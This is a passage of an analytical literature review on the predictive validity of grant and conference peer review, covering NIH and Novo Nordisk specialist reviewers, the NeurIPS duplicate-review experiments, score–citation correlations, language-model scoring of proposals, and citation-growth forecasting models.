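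As with the NIH panels, some of the Novo Nordisk specialists' advantage may come from knowing the applicant, and this analysis does not control for the applicant's publication record.

Specialist knowledge doesn't help with every kind of forecast. In *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*, Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues (2020) asked cancer specialists to forecast trial results. The specialists' AUC was 0.52, close to chance, and their Brier scores were worse than if they had answered 50% every time. A treatment that reaches a randomized trial has already convinced many specialists, so the remaining uncertainty may be about things they don't know.

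Franzoni (2025), in *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, registered a randomized trial that could settle some of this. Biomedical scientists predict a project's publications, citations and other outcomes. The trial randomly assigns each scientist a project close to their own work or a more distant one that they are still minimally competent to judge. At least 490 evaluations were planned, enough to detect a difference in accuracy of just over a third of a standard deviation, so the trial could miss a smaller advantage. Franzoni and Stanaj (2026), in *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes*, invited other researchers to forecast the trial's result while it ran, until mid-March 2026. No results appear to be public yet.

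### Reliable rejections and unreliable praise

Franzoni and colleagues also measured the error in each score. They ranked funded projects by outcome, divided them into fifths, and took the absolute difference between each project's fifth and the reviewer's score. Specialists made larger errors than other reviewers on average. They did better when they gave poor scores and worse when they gave the best score, which the paper describes as a tendency to overestimate the projects they favor.

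There is little evidence on how accurate specialists are when they rate a project poorly. Only 14 of the 682 evaluations that specialists gave to funded projects were in the two worst fifths, because the foundation rarely funded what a specialist disliked. In the fitted model, specialists are more accurate from the middle score onwards, but in the raw averages for the middle score, their errors were slightly larger than other reviewers' on three of the four outcomes. Still, the 14 cases are suggestive, since most of these projects turned out badly. The foundation had funded them despite a specialist's objection, presumably because other reviewers were enthusiastic.

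The finding about "yes" is partly an artefact of ranking scores and outcomes against different groups. A top score places a proposal in the best fifth of all applications, whereas the outcome ranking includes only funded projects. About half of the scores for funded projects were top scores, but only a fifth of outcomes can be in the top fifth, so at least three in five top scores had to count as errors however good the reviewers were. If outcomes were random, a top score would miss by two quintiles on average. For field-adjusted citations, specialists' top scores missed by 2.2 quintiles and other reviewers' by 2.0.

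Projects given a top score by a specialist had about a third fewer citations than projects given a top score by another reviewer, and about a quarter fewer after adjusting for field and year. Specialists also gave their top score more often, to 22% of proposals compared with 17% for other reviewers. They may overrate the importance of their own area, favour proposals that confirm what they already believe, or deliberately promote their field. Franzoni and colleagues could not tell which, but they found no sign that specialists were backing novel and therefore riskier projects.

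Gallo and Glisson concluded that reviewers in general judge weak proposals more reliably than strong ones, and specialists may do the same. In their review of 48 studies, 91% of those that included unfunded applicants found some predictive validity, compared with 71% of those that did not. Range restriction would produce such a gap, but so would the effect of the funding itself. Their own data on 227 grants weakly support the same conclusion. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), grants that yielded no publications had a median score of 1.9, while productive grants had a median of 1.7.

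### Reviewers who know the applicant's work

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Danielle Li, coauthor of the large NIH study, had already concluded that closeness makes reviewers both better informed and more biased, and that the benefit slightly outweighs the harm.

Li's earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), explains the method in detail. It covers almost 100,000 NIH applications and counts a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get cited more, so closeness is correlated with merit. Li therefore compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of reviewers on the same committee, but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones but similar scientific qualifications.

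Permanent members were biased toward applicants who were close to them. Each additional close member raised an applicant's chance of funding by about 3%, as much as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. But the correlation between scores and outcomes was more than 50% higher for applicants with at least one close member. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li estimated that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%.

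Li's study has an advantage over most in this literature because it measures the quality of rejected applications too. Researchers often apply to the NIH with work that is nearly finished, and publish it whether or not they win the grant. Li matched application titles to the applicants' later papers and kept only papers published too soon for the grant to have affected them. But this means reviewers were partly judging results that already existed, so the study is weaker evidence that specialists can foresee the value of an untested idea.

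Li and Franzoni agree that specialist knowledge helps, but their results differ on which applications it helps reviewers judge. Franzoni and colleagues read Li's results as showing that committees with members close to the applicant's field were better at recognising strong NIH applications but no better at recognising weak ones, which is the reverse of the Novo Nordisk pattern. The Novo Nordisk data include only 14 negative verdicts, so it seems premature to conclude that specialists are mainly useful for identifying weak applications.

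### The penalty for novel proposals

Specialists sometimes judge proposals in their own area more harshly than those outside it. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a real competition at an American medical school for research ideas on endocrine-related disease. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 evaluators, who did not know the applicants' names. The evaluators gave 2,130 scores for likely impact, on a scale from 1 to 10. They scored proposals lower the closer these were to their own work, with a difference of 1.1 points between the closest and most distant pairs of evaluator and proposal. That is large, given that scores typically varied by 1.7 points after allowing for differences between proposals and between evaluators.

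Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more flaws. This fits the Novo Nordisk results if anonymity accounts for the difference, since a reviewer can hardly favour a colleague without knowing who applied. If specialists do notice more flaws, a proposal gains an unfair advantage when nobody on the panel understands it well.

Boudreau and colleagues also measured each proposal's novelty. A professional librarian assigned standard medical keywords to the proposals, and the researchers calculated what share of each one's keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of some 21 million biomedical articles. A little novelty raised the score, but the most novel proposals were marked down about as much as those closest to an evaluator's field. The researchers argue that this is probably because experts misunderstand ideas that don't fit their existing picture of the subject.

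However, the experiment measured scores, not outcomes. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that highly novel proposals may be worse on average, in which case the penalty is accurate. An accurate penalty could still be harmful if novel projects usually fail but occasionally succeed spectacularly, because a reviewer who correctly predicts the typical result will reject the projects that a funder looking for breakthroughs most wants. Standard review forms tend to obscure this risk aversion by combining risk and return in one score. Bento (2025), in *Bias in Grant Peer Review*, has registered a field experiment to test whether a different form can reveal it.

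### Disagreement and language models

Even if bold proposals divide reviewers, a funder that looked for disagreement instead of relying on the average score would struggle to identify them, because reviewers disagree about nearly everything. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,267 applications to two British research councils and found a mean correlation of only 0.24 between individual reviewers' scores. With three reviewers per proposal, chance alone would typically make the observed spread of scores vary by about half its average, even if every proposal were equally controversial. Who disagrees may be more informative than how widely the scores vary, as the projects funded over a specialist's objection suggest.

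Reviewers can disagree often and still be good forecasters. Suppose each score is the sum of a judgment that all reviewers share and independent noise. A correlation of 0.24 between two reviewers then implies that one reviewer's score has a correlation of √0.24, or 0.49, with the shared judgment, and that the average of three reviewers' scores has a correlation of 0.70 with it. But if a specialist disagrees because of something the others don't know, part of what this calculation treats as noise is knowledge, and averaging dilutes it. Reviewers can also agree because they share a mistake, such as an excessive dislike of novelty.

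Members of the final selection panels agreed more, with a mean correlation of 0.38. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that panellists use the scale more consistently. Panellists had also seen the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which probably explains some of the higher agreement.

Thelwall and colleagues mainly wanted to see whether language models could do the reviewers' job. The best of the six models was Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized Google model that anyone can download. They had it score each application ten times with different wording and averaged the results. Its scores correlated at 0.19 with those of individual reviewers, a little below the 0.24 between reviewers, and at 0.14 with those of individual panellists. On the simple assumption above, 0.19 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38 with the reviewers' shared judgment, compared with 0.49 for a human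 reviewer. Given two applications, the model would give the higher score to the one with the better average human score 57% to 61% of the time.

These figures probably understate what language models can do. Confidentiality rules required models that could run on a secure server, which excluded the strongest ones, and the models were given only two sections of each application. More fundamentally, the study measured agreement with reviewers, not the outcomes of the research, so a model could score perfectly while repeating all the reviewers' errors, or score worse because it correctly disagreed with them.

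In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) used Gemma, a large language model, to score 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. When Gemma was given only titles and summaries, its scores correlated at 0.33 with the experts', about 56% of the correlation between the experts themselves. With the full text the correlation fell to 0.24, so the model may have relied on superficial cues such as the choice of topic. The experts' scores were also a doubtful standard, because Wennerås and Wold found in a well-known 1997 analysis of the same competition that women had to be substantially more productive than men to receive comparable scores.

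## The NeurIPS double-review experiments and the fate of the papers

In 2014 and 2021, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the leading conferences in machine learning, tested how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. It sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Both times, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The chairs of the 2014 conference later found that, among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had almost no relation to citation counts, even though reading a finished paper should make impact easier to predict than reading a grant proposal.

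### The 2014 experiment

Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as chairs of the 2014 conference and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions to be reviewed by two separate committees. They split the reviewers between the committees at random, but divided the area chairs, who oversee the reviews and help make the decisions, by hand so that both committees covered every subject. Authors replied to each set of reviews separately, and the conference accepted any paper that either committee chose to accept. Four papers dropped out, which left 166.

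| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers, or 25.9%. (The paper's main text gives 25.0%, but the appendix has the correct figure.) If each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would have disagreed on 37.5% on average, so disagreement was a little under a third lower than under random selection.

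The committees agreed much less on which papers to accept than on which to reject. Each committee accepted about half of the papers that the other accepted, compared with a quarter expected by chance. Each rejected about 82% of the papers that the other rejected, compared with three quarters expected by chance. The acceptance figure is imprecise because so few papers were accepted, and Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would confirm between 38% and 64% of acceptances.

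The result shocked many researchers, but people who had forecast it came quite close. Cortes predicted 25% disagreement and Lawrence 20%, and the median forecast on SciCast, a public forecasting site, was around 30%.

### What a reviewer's score contains

To find out where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts. The score that reviewer j gives paper i is

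y_ij = f_i + b_j + e_ij.

Here f_i is the quality that all reviewers see in paper i, b_j is reviewer j's general generosity or harshness, and e_ij is reviewer j's personal opinion of paper i. They fitted the model to about 6,000 scores and estimated the variances of the three parts at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After they corrected for generous and harsh reviewers, about half of the remaining variance was shared (1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50). They call the shared part "objective quality", but it is only what reviewers have in common, which may include a shared prejudice.

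The average scores of the two committees had a correlation of 0.55, and Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with the model's 0.50. That comparison seems mistaken. The model's 0.50 is the expected correlation between two individual reviewers. A committee had at least three reviewers per paper, and averaging three scores cuts the variance of personal opinion to a third. The committees' averages should therefore have a correlation of

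1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27 / 3) = 0.75.

The observed 0.55 has a standard error of 0.065, so the two committees agreed clearly less than the model predicts. Discussion among reviewers may be the reason. When reviewers discuss a paper, their scores move closer to each other but not necessarily to the other committee's scores. The model would count this agreement within a committee as shared quality.

The difference is enough to explain why decisions were so unstable. If scores are bell-shaped and each committee accepts its best quarter of papers, each would accept about 64% of the other's choices with a correlation of 0.75, and 51% with a correlation of 0.55. The lower figure is almost exactly what happened. Cortes and Lawrence's own simulation, which assumed three reviewers whose scores were half personal opinion, produced a little over 60%.

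Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly and still choose badly, for example if both selected papers by counting their references. They also argue that if reviewers make mistakes, inconsistent ones may be preferable, because consistent mistakes could shut out the same kind of paper every time.

### The 2021 repeat

By 2021 the conference had more than five times as many submissions as in 2014, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become noisier. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment as chairs of the 2021 conference and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The repeat included 882 papers that were still under review when authors first saw their reviews. Unlike in 2014, the area chairs didn't know which papers were duplicates.

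The results were nearly the same. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%, compared with 35.1% for two lotteries with the same acceptance rate. In 50.6% of all acceptances by either committee, the other committee rejected the paper. The correlation between the committees' average scores was 0.575 after the first reviews and 0.586 at the end, so the authors' replies and weeks of discussion barely increased agreement on scores.

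Some of these splits were close calls. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might go the other way, and counting those cases as agreement lowers the disagreement rate to 16.0%. Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked the senior people responsible for the split papers what had happened. In 48% of the responses, they described the paper as a borderline case with no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

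The committees agreed even less about which papers deserved a talk or a "spotlight", which are reserved for the most promising work. They made 54 such recommendations in total but agreed on only three papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that if the conference had accepted only these highlighted papers, the other committee would have rejected 88.8% of the choices, only slightly better than the roughly 97% expected by chance.

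That figure includes reversals that were milder than a rejection. The other committee rejected 26 of the 54 highlighted papers (48%), compared with 51% of the papers that one committee had accepted as ordinary posters. Highlighted papers were therefore about as likely as posters to be rejected by a second committee. If reviewers could reliably recognize exceptional work, we would expect highlighted papers to be rejected much less often.

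Some authors put more effort into defending whichever copy of their paper had the better reviews, which may have exaggerated the disagreement. In 50 cases, they replied only to the reviews of that copy. Only two of those 50 papers were accepted, so the effect on the split decisions was probably small.

The experiments also allow a test of impact that ordinary conference data don't. The 2021 conference published the 99 papers that both committees accepted and nearly all of the 203 that only one accepted. Comparing the two groups' later citations would show whether a second committee's approval predicts impact. Since both groups were published at NeurIPS, the extra attention that publication there brings wouldn't distort the comparison.

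### Citations seven years later

In 2021 Cortes and Lawrence looked up the 2014 papers on Semantic Scholar, a database of academic literature. They compared each paper's average score with log₁₀(1 + citations). For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.051, with a standard error of 0.049.

They describe this as no correlation, but the data can't rule out a small one. The true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about -0.05 and 0.15. Even a correlation of 0.15 would explain only about 2% of the variance in citations.

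To trace the rejected papers, Cortes and Lawrence searched for papers with similar titles that listed the original contact author, and found 680 of the 1,264. Of these, 427 had appeared in other journals or conferences, and the rest were available only as preprints or files online. For the 680 papers, the correlation between score and citations was 0.22, with a standard error of 0.038. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

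Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the 2014 reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones. "Good" seems too strong a word for a correlation of 0.22. But the 584 missing papers probably include many that their authors abandoned. If those had low scores and few citations, leaving them out makes the reviewers look worse at recognizing weak papers than they were.

*Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (Lawrence, 2024) repeated the comparison with nearly ten years of citations and found the same pattern, so the near-zero correlation for accepted papers is unlikely to result from counting citations too early.

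### How much unreliable scores can explain

If another committee would have given a paper a quite different score, no one can expect that score to predict the paper's future very well. The reliability of a score is the correlation between two independent scorings of the same papers, here 0.55. If a committee's score is a shared judgment plus noise, as assumed earlier for grant reviewers, and the noise has nothing to do with the paper's later success, the score has a correlation with the shared judgment of

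√0.55 = 0.74.

This correlation of 0.74 is also the highest the score can have with any outcome. The score would reach it for citations only if the shared judgment predicted them perfectly. If the shared judgment has a correlation of R with citations, the score has a correlation of 0.74R. The observed correlation was 0.051, which gives an R of about 0.07, so sending each accepted paper to hundreds of reviewers and averaging their scores would barely have improved the forecast.

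This calculation is a little unfair to the reviewers, because 0.55 is the reliability across all submissions and the accepted papers have a much narrower range of scores. If a conference accepts the top quarter of a bell-shaped distribution, the spread of scores among accepted papers is about 0.49 of the original. Putting that into the formula for range restriction lowers the ceiling to

0.74 × 0.49 / √(1 - 0.55 + 0.55 × 0.24) = 0.48.

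That is still more than nine times the observed correlation. Unreliable scores can't be the main explanation.

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) reports similar results for 8,655 submissions to the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading machine-learning conference. The estimated reliability is 0.33 for one reviewer and 0.66 for the average of the four that a paper typically has, so the ceiling is about 0.81. These estimates come from agreement among reviewers of the same copy of a paper, so they may be too high for the same reason as the 0.75 above.

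Range restriction explains part of the difference in correlation between accepted and rejected papers. On the same assumptions, scores vary about one and a half times as much among the rejected three quarters as among the accepted quarter. If an extra point on the score predicted the same proportional gain in citations in both groups, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would correspond to about 0.15 among accepted ones and about 0.3 across all submissions. The observed 0.051 is nearly two standard errors below 0.15. Chance could account for the rest of the difference, but it is also quite possible that scores are less informative near the top of the range.

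### What the reviewers were trying to judge

A better explanation for the low correlation is that the reviewers weren't trying to predict citations. NeurIPS asked them to consider whether a paper was technically sound, clear, original and significant, and to combine these judgments into a single score from 1 to 10. A flawless proof about a problem few people study may deserve a high score and still get few citations.

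The 2014 form also asked reviewers about impact. They answered 2 if the work was different enough to have a major impact on part of the field, and 1 if it was incremental. For accepted papers, the average answer had a correlation of 0.16 with citations, three times that of the main score. The two committees' answers had a correlation of only 0.27 with each other, which limits their possible correlation with citations to about 0.52. Dividing 0.16 by 0.52 suggests that the judgment the committees shared had a correlation of roughly 0.3 with citations. This is a crude estimate, because the 0.27 comes from all the duplicated papers and the 0.16 only from accepted ones. But it suggests that asking directly about impact, and asking more reviewers, would forecast citations noticeably better than the usual score does.

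Of the ratings on the review form, reviewers' confidence in their own review was the best predictor of citations, with a correlation of 0.25 for accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also attracts citations. Another possibility is that the confidence rating mostly reflects the size of a paper's audience, since popular topics have more reviewers who are familiar with them and more people to cite a paper.

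Confident reviewers agree with each other more. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) found that at ICLR 2023, the correlation between two reviewers' scores rose from 0.24 at a low confidence level to 0.49 at the highest. But only 10% of reviewers reported the highest level, and better-rated papers tended to have less confident reviews. A conference that relied on its most confident reviewers would therefore have few reviews to go on for many of its highest-rated submissions.

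### Reviewers at journals

Journals in other fields show a similar pattern, according to Clancy's literature review. The largest study is by Card and DellaVigna (2020), who followed about 30,000 submissions to four top economics journals from roughly 2004 to 2013. Economists usually circulate drafts before publication, so Card and DellaVigna could also count citations to rejected papers. Papers with better reviewer recommendations were more likely to be among the most-cited 2%. Rejected papers with better recommendations also tended to get more citations, which the journal's prestige can't explain because it didn't publish them.

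Siler, Lee and Bero (2014) studied submissions from 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. Among 89 papers that the journals sent to reviewers and then rejected, better initial scores were weakly associated with more citations. Among 40 accepted papers, the association was also positive but too weak to distinguish from chance. A sample of 40 is too small to distinguish any correlation below about 0.3 from chance, so we can't tell from this study whether reviewers are worse at ranking accepted papers than rejected ones.

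In the same study, the three journals rejected the 14 submissions that went on to collect the most citations, and accepted the fifteenth most cited. Other journals published the highly cited rejects fairly quickly, in every case within 500 days of the original submission. A rejection by one journal matters less when authors can try another. Grant applicants often have fewer alternatives, and a project that nobody funds may never produce a paper whose value others could recognize later.

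Teplitskiy and Bakanic (2016) found no significant relation between scores and citations for 167 articles that the *American Sociological Review* published in the 1970s. A sample that small would miss a correlation of 0.1 about three times out of four, so the null result is weak evidence by itself. The text of the reviews is more informative. None of the reviews in the sample explicitly discussed a paper's citation prospects, and only about 20% of positive comments and 6% of negative ones concerned the choice of topic, which probably strongly affects how many people will cite a paper. Reviewers mostly gave general impressions, assessed the argument or made specific criticisms. This supports the idea that reviewers' scores predict impact badly partly because reviewers are not assessing impact.

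### Newer studies of machine-learning conferences

In larger samples, the correlation for accepted papers is small but real. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) compared scores with the logarithm of citations per month for accepted papers that had at least one citation. For 7,801 NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2023, the correlation was between 0.085 and 0.103 each year. For 4,920 ICLR papers from 2018 to 2023, it was between 0.12 and 0.19.

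The NeurIPS correlations are close to the 0.09 that Fang and colleagues' analysis implies for well-scored NIH grants. The fields and methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but these results show no sign that reviewers rank finished papers much better than proposals when the work has already passed a selection.

The correlation may be weak partly because citation rates differ between topics. But when Hoepner and colleagues separated the ICLR 2023 papers by field, the correlation became stronger in some fields and disappeared in others.

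*ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.18 between human ratings and citations for accepted papers from several conferences, in line with the ICLR results. It reports 0.49 for rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, but this figure is doubtful. The 0.49 covers only the 1,000 most-cited of 2,365 such papers, so the sample was selected by citations, the outcome being predicted. It also doesn't fit the paper's own averages. The most-cited tenth of those papers had a mean rating of 5.32 and the least-cited tenth 5.06, whereas a correlation near 0.5 would normally produce a gap of more than a point.

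Huang and Zhou found the strongest relation in any of these studies, a correlation of 0.57 between review scores and about 17 months of citations across 126 ICLR 2025 submissions. They deliberately chose papers from across the whole scale of scores, including the rare extremes, which raises the correlation. Their two reliability estimates imply that scores in this sample vary about 1.9 times as widely as those of ordinary submissions. Adjusting for this lowers the correlation to about 0.34. The 2014 results for rejected papers suggest a similar figure, 0.3, for a whole pool of submissions, although Huang and Zhou's figure may also include some benefit from acceptance itself.

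They also cite Tran and colleagues' (2020) analysis of ICLR 2020, which found much weaker correlations within the accepted and rejected groups than they did.

| Conference | Accepted papers | Rejected papers | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 | 0.05 | 0.22 | Cortes and Lawrence |
| NeurIPS 2021–2023 | 0.09–0.10 | | Hoepner and colleagues |
| ICLR 2018–2023 | 0.12–0.19 | | Hoepner and colleagues |
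| ICLR 2020 | 0.17 (posters only) | 0.22 (including withdrawn) | Tran and colleagues |
| Several, 2018–2025 | 0.18 | | Rasool and colleagues |
| ICLR 2025, widely spread scores | 0.43 | 0.41 | Huang and Zhou |

The last row is based on only 74 accepted and 34 rejected papers, so it shouldn't outweigh the rows above it, which cover thousands of papers.

Authors may know something about their papers that reviewers don't. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers who had submitted several papers to the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning to rank them by quality just after the deadline. Among accepted papers, those that authors ranked first averaged 27.4 citations over 16 months, and those they ranked last averaged 13.8. For each author's papers with the highest and lowest review scores, the averages were 25.6 and 17.6, and the difference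 was not statistically significant.

Su and colleagues conclude that authors predict citations better than reviewers do. For accepted papers, this conclusion depends heavily on a single paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first and reviewers scored below the authors' other submissions. With about 280 authors in the comparison, this paper adds roughly 3.5 citations to the average of whichever group it falls in. Without it, the gap between the top and bottom groups would be about 10 citations for the authors' rankings and 11 for the reviewers' scores. The evidence for the authors is stronger among rejected papers, where the papers they ranked first had nearly twice as many citations as those they ranked last (12.4 against 6.4), while the papers reviewers scored best and worst hardly differed (10.0 against 9.2). The result held up when Su and colleagues controlled for self-citations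 and for when the preprint appeared, which makes it less likely that authors simply promoted their favourites more.

Citations can also miss the papers that change what a field works on. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, used the citation links among 36,113 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 to measure how far the research that followed a paper departed from the research it built on. Reviewers' scores had practically no correlation with this measure (at most 0.005 in either direction), and accepted papers scored no higher on it than rejected ones. Reviewers may be unable to recognize such papers, but the measure also has problems. It covers only 62% of the submissions, ignores citations from outside ICLR, and places a prize-winning paper on score-based generative models, a method behind many image generators, at only the 26th percentile.

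## Early citations as a forecast of long-run citations

A paper's early citations predict its long-run citations better than reviewers do. For 7,276 Italian papers, one year of citations combined with the journal's standing gave a clearly better forecast than expert grades. The method works worst for papers that researchers recognize late, which include some of the most influential ones. It is also useless to a funder choosing among proposals, who has only the applicants' records and a written plan. Forecasts from authors' records are weaker than they first appeared. Recent models given only a title and abstract rank papers surprisingly well, probably in large part because they detect popular topics.

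### A formula for the growth of citations

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, proposed that the citations a paper has collected by time t after publication follow

c(t) = m[exp(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1].

The formula combines appeal, accumulated attention and ageing. Appeal (λ) is how new and important other researchers find the paper compared with other papers. Accumulated attention means papers with many citations are more visible and so attract more, which is why the formula contains an exponential. Ageing means interest fades as later work absorbs the idea.

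Φ describes the ageing and is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of the value in brackets. It rises from 0 at publication towards 1. The parameter μ sets how soon the citations arrive, since Φ reaches one half when t = e^μ, and a larger σ spreads them over a longer period. Finally, m is the average number of references in a new paper. Wang, Song and Barabási set it to 30 for every paper and report that their results don't depend on this choice.

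Differentiating the formula gives the rate at which new citations arrive:

dc/dt = λ(c + m)P(t),

where P(t) is the rate at which Φ increases. Every paper therefore behaves as if it had started with m citations. Without that head start, an uncited paper could never attract its first citation.

As Φ approaches 1, a paper's total citations approach m(e^λ − 1), which depends only on the paper's appeal, λ. A small difference in appeal can make a large difference to that total. Suppose two papers have both reached Φ = 0.3. The one with λ = 1.5 has 30(e^0.45 − 1), or about 17 citations, and the one with λ = 2 has about 25. They will end with about 104 and 192, so the gap grows from about 8 citations to about 87.

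A forecast has to infer λ from early citations, but an early count determines only the product of λ and Φ. A paper with 17 citations could have λ = 1.5 and Φ = 0.3, λ = 1 and Φ = 0.45, or λ = 2.25 and Φ = 0.2, which would give final totals of 104, 52 and 255 respectively. Only the shape of the early citation curve can distinguish these cases, and after five years that curve consists of a few noisy annual counts.

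The distinction between speed and volume also matters for journals. The impact factor of *Cell*, which counts only recent citations, fell from 38.7 in 1998 to around 30 over the next decade. But according to the model, the journal's ultimate citations per paper rose from 366 in 1996 to 573 in 2005, while the typical time its papers took to collect citations grew from 2.4 to 4 years. The totals are extrapolations, but they illustrate how a short citation window can understate the impact of papers that are cited slowly.

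### Tests of the formula

Wang, Song and Barabási tested the formula on papers from the *Physical Review* journals. For each paper from the 1960s, they estimated λ, μ and σ from its first five years and forecast its citations at year 30, with a range to allow for errors in the estimates. The true count fell within the range for 93.5% of papers. Three older growth curves, the logistic, Bass and Gompertz models, gave forecasts that were more than two standard deviations too low for more than half of the papers.

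The ranges seem to extend two standard deviations either way, so about 95% of papers should fall inside them if the uncertainty is right. The 93.5% therefore shows that the ranges were about as wide as they needed to be. It doesn't show that the forecasts were precise, because a range of 0 to 10,000 citations for every paper would score even better. *Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications* (Stegehuis, Litvak and Waltman, 2015) also treats uncertainty as part of the forecast. Its model produces a probability distribution for a paper's future citations, with the journal's impact factor as one of two predictors.

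Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*, repeated the analysis and concluded that the model predicted long-term citations less accurately than short-term citations alone did. For 14.75% of papers, the estimates were implausibly large, with μ above 5 and λ above 10. If time is in years, μ = 5 means that a paper takes about 148 years to reach the halfway point of Φ, and λ = 10 implies a total of more than 660,000 citations.

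*Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014) attributes the large average errors to overfitting, or fitting the noise in the data, which standard methods can prevent by penalizing extreme estimates. It also claims that the model beat the simple approach with or without such a correction, which contradicts the critics. The two teams may have measured accuracy differently. If one paper in seven gets a greatly inflated forecast, the average error will be enormous even when the typical error is small. The ambiguity between λ and Φ makes this kind of failure unsurprising, and anyone using the formula for individual papers would need the correction.

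Reia and Fontanari (2021) ran a longer test in *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*. They took 4,669 physics papers from 1960 to 1968 that had at least 10 citations in their first five years, estimated the parameters from ten years of data, and forecast each paper's total citations at year 50. Their baseline assumed no citations after year 10. They also sorted the papers into four groups by the shape of their full 50-year citation history.

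For the 36% of papers whose citations came earliest, the baseline was the best forecast. For the other three groups, the formula clearly beat the baseline and two other forecasting methods. But it did poorly on the 374 papers whose citations came latest, with an average error of about 40%. About 60% of those late papers were among the most-cited tenth of the sample, so the formula did poorly on many of the papers a funder would most like to identify.

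Reia and Fontanari go too far in concluding that citation counts are essentially worthless for evaluation because papers with the highest long-run counts have no distinctive early record. The four groups had similar counts after two years, but by year 10 the late group already had the highest median. Sixty percent of 374 is about 224 papers, so roughly half of the top tenth belonged to other groups. The sample also leaves out the four fifths of papers with fewer than 10 early citations. Early counts may well be better at separating those papers from the rest than at ranking the rest, just as range restriction makes reviewers' scores less predictive.

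### Early citations against reviewers' grades

Abramo, D'Angelo and Reale (2019), in *Peer review vs bibliometrics*, compared early citations and expert judgment on the same papers. Italy's first national research assessment had asked reviewers to grade work from 2001 to 2003 against international standards, on a four-grade scale from "excellent" for the top 20% to "limited" for the bottom 40%. The researchers ranked 7,276 of these papers in the sciences, excluding medicine, against papers worldwide by their citations in January 2018, at least 14 years after publication. They then converted each paper's early record into the same four grades.

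They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. A kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Reviewers' grades had a weighted agreement of 75.1% with the citation grades, but chance alone would have given 69.9%. The kappa is therefore (0.751 − 0.699) / (1 − 0.699), or about 0.17.

| Forecast | Exact grade correct | Kappa | Correlation with final grade | Share of "excellent" forecasts that proved right |
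|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 40% | 0.17 | 0.23 | 62% |
| Early score after one year | 48% | 0.35 | 0.45 | 67% |
| Early score after three years | 60% | 0.55 | 0.68 | 76% |
| "Excellent" for every paper | 46% | 0 | | 46% |

The last row is a benchmark calculated from their data. Institutions had submitted their best work, and 46% of it reached the top grade, so calling every paper excellent would have predicted the exact grade more often than the reviewers did, and almost as often as the one-year score. The kappas and correlations show that both forecasts contained information, though not much in the reviewers' case.

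The early score outperformed the reviewers in all eight disciplines. After one year, the gap was smallest in civil engineering, where the early score had a kappa of 0.25 and the reviewers 0.16. Reviewers did best in physics, at 0.25, and worst in agricultural and veterinary sciences, at 0.08. Early citations worked best in biology, where the three-year score had a kappa of 0.65.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the reviewers. The early score combines citations and the journal's impact factor, weighted to best predict later citations, whereas the reviewers were grading quality. The final count also includes the early citations, so part of the agreement is automatic. The reviewers may also have used the same information as the early score, since they overestimated low-impact papers more when the journal had a higher impact factor.

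The reviewers' lowest grades were less reliable than those based on the one-year or three-year score. About 24% of the papers that reviewers graded lowest proved excellent, compared with 18% under the one-year score and 5% under the three-year score. Abramo, D'Angelo and Reale note that only 41 excellent papers received the lowest grade from reviewers, compared with 182 under the one-year score. This probably doesn't favour the reviewers, because they gave the lowest grade to just 174 papers in total, compared with 1,004 under the one-year score.

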